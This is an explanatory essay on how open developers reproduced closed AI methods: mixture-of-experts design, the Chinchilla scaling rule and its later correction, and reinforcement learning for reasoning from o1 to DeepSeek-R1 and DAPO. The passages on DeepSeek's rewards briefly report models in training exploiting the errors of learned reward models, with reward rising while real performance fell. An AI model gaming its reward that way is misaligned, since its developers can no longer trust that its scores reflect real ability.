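Meta adopted the mixture-of-experts design with Llama 4 in April 2025, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with more than a trillion parameters, described in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Its successor, Kimi K3, was by far the largest open-weight model when it was released a year later, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

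| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 21 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | 29 |
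| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 40 |

Kimi K3 takes the use of small experts much further, sending each token to 16 of 896 routed experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists only one dense layer out of 93. Raschka notes that K3 also compresses the large matrices in its expert layers, essentially as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra does. K3.1 Pro, a November 2026 update, mainly changed the attention. The design is now common well beyond China. For example, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab has released Inkling, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters.

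### Why the open models took so long

Rivals probably already knew that the design worked at scale, since Google had published GLaM 15 months before GPT-4's release. The papers left open whether a mixture-of-experts model could become the best assistant on the market, and the leaks suggested that it could. Mixtral came out less than six months after Hotz's claim, so the leaks may have encouraged Mistral. But the company had existed only since the spring of 2023 and could hardly have released such a model much earlier.

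Two details of Mixtral match accounts of GPT-4 but have ordinary explanations. It has eight experts, as in Hotz's account, and uses two at a time, as in the SemiAnalysis account. GShard and GLaM already used two experts per token, and eight is a convenient number because a typical AI server holds eight chips. Dai and colleagues mention 8 and 16 experts as common choices. DeepSeek must have begun its own mixture-of-experts work before Mistral released Mixtral, because by January 2024 it had trained a 16-billion-parameter model and started on a 145-billion-parameter version.

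A shortage of compute doesn't explain the delay well, because the design saves compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and finished pretraining in less than two months. It reports that the whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens required roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times as much, for Meta's largest model of July 2024, which was dense.

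Compute mattered more for matching GPT-4's size. If the SemiAnalysis figures are right, GPT-4's experts alone used 222 billion parameters per token, 17 times Mixtral's active total. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mixtral scored 70.6% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Rivals took nine months to release a working version of the design (Mixtral) and 21 months to release one that reached GPT-4's score (DeepSeek-V3, at 88.5%).

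Meta is the best test of the remaining explanation, a lack of engineering skill. It had the compute, and it must have known about the idea, because one of its engineers had publicly backed the leak a year before Llama 3's largest model appeared. Meta's team said it chose a dense network to keep training stable, and instability was one of the three obstacles listed in the Switch Transformer paper. The choice was reasonable for a company with plenty of chips, because a failed run at that scale would have wasted more than the design could save. Some of Meta's delay was therefore deliberate, and not due to a lack of skill.

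DeepSeek's account of V3 shows how much work the other obstacles took. With experts spread over several servers, the chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on calculation, so the engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that does both at once. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved part of every chip for moving data. They reported no unrecoverable loss spikes and no restarts from earlier checkpoints. The step from the 16-billion-parameter model to V3 took eleven months, which is probably about how long a capable team needed to make the design work at that scale. DeepSeek published most of what it had learned, and Moonshot later released the software that handles communication between K3's experts, so later developers could start from there.

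Knowing OpenAI's exact settings would not have saved these teams much of that work, and the settings soon went out of date. GPT-4, as described in the leak, had 16 very large experts. DeepSeek and Moonshot did better with many small ones, and by 2025 OpenAI's own open-weight models had also moved toward many small experts.

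## Compute-optimal scaling: how a published result was checked and absorbed

In March 2022 DeepMind published a better way to divide training compute between model size and the amount of training text. The rule was simple, about 20 tokens for every parameter, and other developers could follow it without reconstructing anything. Meta's LLaMA, the best-known early model to follow it, still came out eleven months later. Secrecy and ordinary engineering work both contributed to the delay in the cases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This case helps separate the two causes because the method was public from the start.

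### Two answers to the same question

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. A developer with a fixed compute budget C can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The best choice gives the lowest loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, gave the first influential answer to how developers should divide additional compute between a larger model and more training text. The researchers trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By this finding, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion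 tokens. Other developers then built larger models but kept the amount of text about the same. DeepMind, for example, also trained its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Next, they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. The third method fitted a formula to all the results:

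L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is from too little text. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, so model size and the amount of text should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

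At the budgets of the time, this worked out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N². For a budget of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP:

N = √(5.8 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 70 billion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens

DeepMind had already trained Gopher with about the same amount of compute, but with four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much text. It then trained the recommended model, Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), so not quite all of the gain came from the split between parameters and text. The team had only these two comparable runs at full scale, but the gain was large, and Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run.

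### Who knew before March 2022

DeepMind must have had the main result before it trained Chinchilla, but how long before is not public. The most direct evidence about other closed developers is Buck's report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the scaling laws.

A weaker clue comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who reportedly said at an online meetup in 2021 that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more compute. If model size stays about the same while compute rises, the amount of training data has to rise, so the remark would fit a plan to train on much more text. But The Decoder's *OpenAI* is based on an attendee's notes for this remark, and the attendee removed them at Altman's request. In a forum thread, *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, one participant asked whether Altman had actually said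 that OpenAI was training a GPT-3 variant for longer or whether another participant had inferred it. Even if OpenAI planned to use more text, it may not have known the best ratio of data to model size.

If Buck is right, DeepMind's closest rivals learned little from its paper. The paper mainly helped developers who could not afford hundreds of experimental runs, as well as academics and open projects.

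### Eleven months from the paper to LLaMA

Some developers learned of the result too late to apply it fully. BigScience, an international research project, was already training the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM when the paper appeared. The team had collected 341 billion tokens and planned to use each once. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the team responded to the new scaling laws by training its large models on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text. This was 7% more than planned, while the 20-to-1 rule called for ten times the planned amount. The team had no more text ready and could not shrink a model that was already half-trained.

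| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
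| Cerebras-GPT 13B | April 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion (active) | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion (active) | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

Not every developer had used the old ratio. Epoch AI's table of open-weight models includes Google's UL2, which was trained on 50 tokens per parameter and came out only six weeks after the Chinchilla paper. Google and DeepMind shared a parent company, so the UL2 team may have heard of the result early, or it may have had its own reasons for a long training run.

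Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LLaMA* that the Chinchilla scaling laws had inspired their approach. Their 65-billion-parameter model had almost the same ratio of training tokens to parameters as Chinchilla. It beat Chinchilla on most common-sense reasoning tests but scored a few points lower on MMLU. Their 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size.

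Training the largest LLaMA model took only about 21 days on 2,048 chips, which doesn't explain the eleven months. Preparing the text probably took longer. Meta's team used only public data, which it had to filter and deduplicate, and ended up with more than four times as many tokens as GPT-3 had used. The data included copies of Wikipedia from June to August 2022, so the team can't have finished assembling it before that summer.

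LLaMA's eleven-month delay is longer than the seven and a half months between ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat, or the nine between GPT-4 and Mixtral. The comparison is rough, since Meta had less reason to hurry before ChatGPT's success, and closed developers may have adopted the new ratio sooner without announcing it. Still, even a published one-line rule can take most of a year to appear in a major open model, so a similar delay for a secret technique is weak evidence that secrecy caused the delay.

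The delay from training cycles may also have grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. A developer that learns of a better method just after starting a long run has to abandon expensive work or wait for its next model.

### What the checks found

The American chip company Cerebras tested the rule on different text before relying on it. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters on the Pile, a public dataset. They also found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They used the smaller models to predict the largest model's loss to within 0.5%, and released the models and code.

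More detailed checks came a year later, after many developers had adopted the rule. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) examined DeepMind's third method, the fitted formula. They did not have the original data, so they extracted 240 usable points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour.

The published formula fitted these points badly. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20 and the other two methods supported that figure. The margins of error were also far too narrow, as it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify them. DeepMind's team confirmed the main cause. Its fitting software had averaged the errors when it should have summed them, and so it stopped too early. Rounding had made the published formula worse still. With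 the errors corrected, the formula becomes

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

and the best ratio returns to about 20. The mistake therefore affected anyone who used the published formula, including researchers who used it to compare developers, but not those who followed the simple rule.

The corrected formula also gives a rough value for the discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates its compute multiplier by dividing the compute spent with the old split by the compute that the best split would need for the same loss. The same calculation for actual models gives the following:

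| Model | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Compute multiplier from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.0 |
| MT-NLG (530 billion parameters, 270 billion tokens) | 0.040 | 0.137 | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.0 |

DeepMind could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. The potential saving grew as developers made their models larger without adding text. These figures are approximate because they assume that developers trained every model on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods.

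### Why the 2020 answer was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that OpenAI's earlier team went wrong mainly because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually lower it during training, and OpenAI's team had used one long schedule for runs of every length. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both rejected it.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced the old result and then changed the set-up one step at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

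| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, closely reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The warm-up is the opening part of training, in which the learning rate rises to its full value. OpenAI's was so long that small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. Small models therefore seemed to need more text than they really did, which made the best model size appear to grow too fast with compute. The last row has no lowering of the learning rate at all and still matches DeepMind's exponent. (OpenAI's team had first measured 0.88 and arrived at 0.73 after correcting for batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments.)

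Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation for the corrected figure of 0.73. OpenAI's team had left the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, out of its parameter counts. These are a negligible part of a large model but can be half or more of a very small one. When Pearce and Song simulated small models with DeepMind's formula and excluded the embedding parameters, the exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embedding parameters.

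The two explanations overlap, since both involve parameters that matter mainly in small models. Porian and colleagues' account is more complete because it also explains the original 0.88. But their largest model had 901 million parameters, so they tested the explanation at about the scale of OpenAI's experiments, not Chinchilla's.

The correct explanation has spread slowly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the old error to measurements from early in training, which is close to the explanation both groups rejected. Developers could use the 20-to-1 rule without knowing why the earlier one had failed. Research on the formula continues, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that predicts loss better than Chinchilla's in most of its tests.

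### Training beyond the optimum

Touvron and colleagues pointed out in the paper that introduced LLaMA that DeepMind's Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer can cost more to train but less overall, because it is cheaper to run. Under the rule, a 10-billion-parameter model should be trained on about 200 billion tokens, but LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

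According to the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss, and its training would take 30% more compute. It would then save 70 billion operations on every token it processed for users, which would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A popular service can process far more than that. The exact figures are uncertain because, as *TinyLlama* (2024) notes, the scaling laws may be less accurate for small models trained for a long time.

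Dey and colleagues' comparisons show the same effect. Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, was trained with over five times as much compute as the Cerebras model of nearly the same size. It averaged 51% on seven tests, compared with the Cerebras model's 46%. Cerebras had the better method for a fixed training budget, but many users would prefer Pythia because it cost about the same to run and gave better answers.

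By 2024 such overtraining was normal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes deliberately using more training compute to make models cheaper to run, and the 70-billion-parameter version had more than ten times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. The TinyLlama team trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on up to 3 trillion tokens, about 2,700 per parameter, by repeating the training text. In August 2025, Somala and Edelman reported on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022. Recent models had about 400 tokens per parameter, roughly 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

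Part of that growth comes from the spread of mixture-of-experts models, because the ratio counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 when all parameters are counted. The best ratio also now depends on how much use a developer expects its model to get. Closed developers seldom publish their traffic, so outsiders who know the scaling laws still can't work out the ratio that suits a rival.

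## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed the general idea but kept the training recipe secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar benchmark scores, along with a paper on how to train it. As with AlphaFold 2, rivals knew the general idea but had to work out a recipe by experiment. DeepSeek later published many details of its search, including failed attempts.

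### Public research before o1

A language model does better on hard problems if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. By 2024 several groups had published ways to train models to write better chains. STaR, a 2022 method from researchers at Stanford and Google, had a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The researchers kept the chains that ended in the right answer, without having to check the reasoning itself, then fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process.

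OpenAI's published work suggested a different approach. In 2023 OpenAI described process supervision, in which people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong and a reward model learns from the marks. This reward model was better at picking the best of many solutions than one trained only on final answers.

DeepSeek published a mathematics model, DeepSeekMath, in February 2024, along with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm it later used for R1. Rivals also had reason to suspect that OpenAI was working on reasoning, because Reuters had reported in November 2023 that the company had a project called Q* that could solve some school-level mathematics problems.

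### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, said that the model had learned to improve its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning. Charts showed accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rising as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model spent more time thinking about each problem. The post called the training "highly data-efficient" and described habits it produced, such as correcting mistakes and trying another approach when one fails. It also printed several chains of thought from o1-preview, an early version released to customers that day.

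GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved about 10% of the 2024 AIME problems, while o1-preview solved 44.6% and the unreleased o1 solved 74.4%.

OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the reward, the training problems or the underlying model. It also hid the raw chains of thought from customers and showed them a model-written summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, being able to monitor the hidden reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". Hiding the chains made distillation harder, because a rival could collect o1's answers and summaries but not the reasoning behind them.

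People dispute how much the post revealed, and an OpenAI employee opened a public debate about it in June 2026. The post certainly showed that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought keeps improving performance as compute grows, which is expensive to test, but it did not reveal what to reward. Readers could reasonably have guessed that o1 was rewarded for individual steps, as in OpenAI's earlier research, or that it searched through many branching lines of reasoning.

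DeepSeek tried both methods and gave them up. The supplement to the Nature version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists three problems with rewarding single steps: a step is hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a model in training learns to exploit the errors of a learned judge. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had used to look ahead. Text branches into far more possibilities than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. So a developer who had read the post could still lose time on methods that did not work, although DeepSeek does not say how long it spent on these two.

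### The followers

| Released | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | Use through a chat service |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 | Weights |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | Use through Google's service |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | Weights and a paper on the method |
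| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 | A paper on the method |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 158 | Use through xAI's service |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | Use through Anthropic's service |

The lag depends on how closely a rival model has to match the original. Within eleven weeks, QwQ, a downloadable model, had caught up with o1-preview in competition mathematics but was still well behind in science. It scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, more than o1-preview, but only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions on which o1-preview scored 73.3%.

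R1 came closer to o1, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. The version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December scored 79.2% on AIME 2024. The 2025 contest is a fairer test because it was held after R1's release, whereas the 2024 problems had been online for months. R1 solved 75% of the 2025 problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 came out 34 days after the December version of o1, but 130 days after OpenAI reported an AIME score of 74.4% for o1 in September. The longer gap slightly exceeds the average capability lag of three to four months that Epoch AI finds for open-weight models.

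If Q* was an early form of the method behind o1, the reproduction lag from first known use was about 12 months for R1-Lite-Preview (the same as for RoseTTAFold) and 14 months for R1. But press reports gave few details about how Q* worked, so the starting date is uncertain.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. It first trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, using no examples of good reasoning. In a short instruction, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but not how to reason.

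*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward based on simple rules. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the model's solution on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. When it later trained a model with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

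GRPO turns these rewards into changes to the weights. For each question q, the model writes a group of answers o₁ to o_G, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other outcomes give the following:

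| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A rare correct answer to a hard question therefore has a strong effect on the model. If the model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, it learns nothing from that question.

Training then adjusts the weights to increase

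J = average over i of [ min( ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · D ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. If Aᵢ is positive, a larger ρᵢ raises J, so training makes the model more likely to answer in that way. The clip function stops J from rising further once ρᵢ has moved more than a set fraction ε from 1, which keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. As in RLHF, the last term, β · D, penalises drift from a reference model.

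PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses the same clipping but usually needs a second network, about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reject what it has written so far. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but it did almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO made training cheaper and easier, but a rival could have trained a reasoning model without it.

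### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the Nature version of the paper. The January preprint gave the final score as 71.0%. With a majority vote over many answers, the model reached 86.7%. On the hardest problems in MATH, another benchmark, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly wrote words such as "wait" before going back over a step. No one had given it examples of this, although the pretraining text contained plenty of worked mathematics.

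R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each one. AlpacaEval, in the table below, tests answers to general requests.

| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
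| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable reasoning examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

The examples for Dev1 came mostly from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept outputs with correct answers, had its V3 model rewrite them more readably, and had human annotators set and check the style. For Dev2 it added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced coding performance. The 800,000 examples for Dev3 included about 600,000 reasoning examples with checked answers and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. DeepSeek used learned reward models only in the last stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated),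 a survey, explains that by then the model's reasoning was solid enough to tolerate them.

The full pipeline added only two points to R1-Zero's AIME score but more than tripled its AlpacaEval score. Most of the mathematical ability came from the simplest parts of the method, a strong pretrained model and a program that checks answers. The additional stages mainly improved the model's programming and its usefulness as an assistant. A rival who wanted only to match o1 in mathematics therefore had much less to work out than one who wanted a finished product.

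### What the Nature version added

Nature published the peer-reviewed R1 paper in September 2025, with the training cost in its supplement. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the fine-tuning data brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure excludes failed experiments and the pretraining of V3, which cost far more.

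Some of those failures involved small models. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a dense 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method started to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A team that had tried it only on a small model could easily have concluded that it didn't work. OpenAI's announcement gave such a team a reason to try again with a larger one.

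Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the referees' comments led DeepSeek to add technical details and tone down language that described the model as a person. The supplement now attributes R1's vivid first-person reasoning mostly to the style DeepSeek chose for the examples. It also describes the problems used for reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 15,000 in logic and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. DeepSeek still did not publish the training data itself. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* calls for mandatory, structured documentation of data in such research.

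### The details that replications exposed

Outsiders began testing the training method within days. On 24 January 2025, researchers at Berkeley released TinyZero, which applied the same kind of training to a 3-billion-parameter model and a number puzzle called Countdown. The model learned to check its own attempts, and the run cost less than $30. DeepSeek's failures with larger models are consistent with this result, because Countdown is far easier than AIME.

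Matching DeepSeek's results was harder. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, came out on 17 March, eight weeks after R1. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model on which DeepSeek had also tested its method, with a score of 47% on AIME. With GRPO as published, the team reached only 30%. It noted that other groups had met similar trouble and suggested that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. It then added five changes one at a time:

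| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 |
| Also ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Also raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Also penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Also give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Also replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

Most of these fixes are easy to understand once someone has found them. An answer that hits the length limit counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound, so punishing it can train the model against good reasoning. Plain GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. The last fix addresses the zero advantages in the earlier example, which waste a growing share of each batch as the model improves.

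The gain from each change depends on the order in which the team added them, so the individual gains don't show exactly how much each one helps. DAPO also needed only half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but it probably saved less than half the compute, because replacing useless questions means generating extra answers.

The clipping limit helps check the DAPO team's suspicion about missing details. If a useful but unusual token has a probability of 1%, the common setting of ε = 0.2 removes the incentive to raise it above 1.2% in one update, which slows exploration. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek's January preprint included ε in its formula but gave no value. The revised paper disclosed that DeepSeek had set ε to 10 when training R1, which allows a rise to 11%, and its credits describe the large clipping range as a significant improvement.

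The two teams also handled the penalty for drifting from the reference model differently. The DAPO team removed it, since a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. DeepSeek kept it but periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version, every 400 steps in its 32-billion-parameter run. Both solutions worked, so a follower had to notice the problem but could solve it without knowing DeepSeek's method.

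Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached a similar result with a different method, PPO with tuned settings and no drift penalty. It reported 48.1% on AIME from the same Qwen model in a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. The DAPO team had at first scored 17 points lower than DeepSeek because of the omissions in DeepSeek's paper, but two groups had closed the gap by the end of March. Unlike DeepSeek, the DAPO team released its training code and its 17,000 problems, so the next group could start from a complete working system.

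By late 2025 public research had gone well beyond recovering one company's settings. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by researchers at Meta and several universities, drew on more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, over twice what DeepSeek reported for R1. The study found that many details, such as how to average the loss, mainly affect how quickly a model learns, while other choices affect how well it can eventually perform. A developer who lacks a secret setting that mainly affects learning speed can often make up for it with more compute.

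### Copying, parallel work or OpenAI's outputs

One suspected reason the followers were so fast was that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Scientific American recounts press reports from January 2025 that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used their models' outputs to train R1. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's pretraining text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text deliberately.

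Those web pages may well have helped, since reinforcement learning strengthens what a pretrained model can already do some of the time. But they don't explain DeepSeek's speed, because every developer that collects text from the web gets similar pages. Deliberately copying o1's reasoning would have been difficult while OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not completely rule out copying, but thought replications by other groups had shown that DeepSeek's recipe probably works without it. This is a fair reading, although the replications show only that the method works, not what DeepSeek did. DAPO also reached only 50%, on a much smaller model than R1.

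To start from a model that could not have seen o1's outputs, DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 contest, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own assistant version. Reinforcement learning clearly helped without any material from o1, though the scores were far below R1's.

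The same experiment could be important evidence of parallel work. DeepSeek's sentence about it could mean that the training came before o1's announcement, or only that Alibaba had released the starting model by then. If the training came first, DeepSeek had a small working version before OpenAI published anything about o1. Either way, DeepSeek had GRPO seven months before the announcement. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote publicly in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

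The announcement also seems to have mattered. *DeepSeek-R1* credits o1 as the first model to improve its results by lengthening the chain of thought, and uses it as the standard to beat. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B a week after o1-preview, so DeepSeek's experiments on that model must also have come after it. No rival had released a comparable reasoning model before September 2024, but six companies did in the next five and a half months. Moonshot reported 77.5% on AIME for Kimi k1.5 on the day DeepSeek released R1. Both teams did without tree search and rewards for single steps, which neither could have learned from the other's paper.

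Both explanations are probably partly right. Several companies already had strong pretrained models, reinforcement learning software and mathematics problems with known answers. They learned from OpenAI's post that combining these was worth a large investment, and they could find the missing settings themselves. Keeping the recipe secret probably delayed them by months at most, and they spent part of that time on ordinary training and product work.

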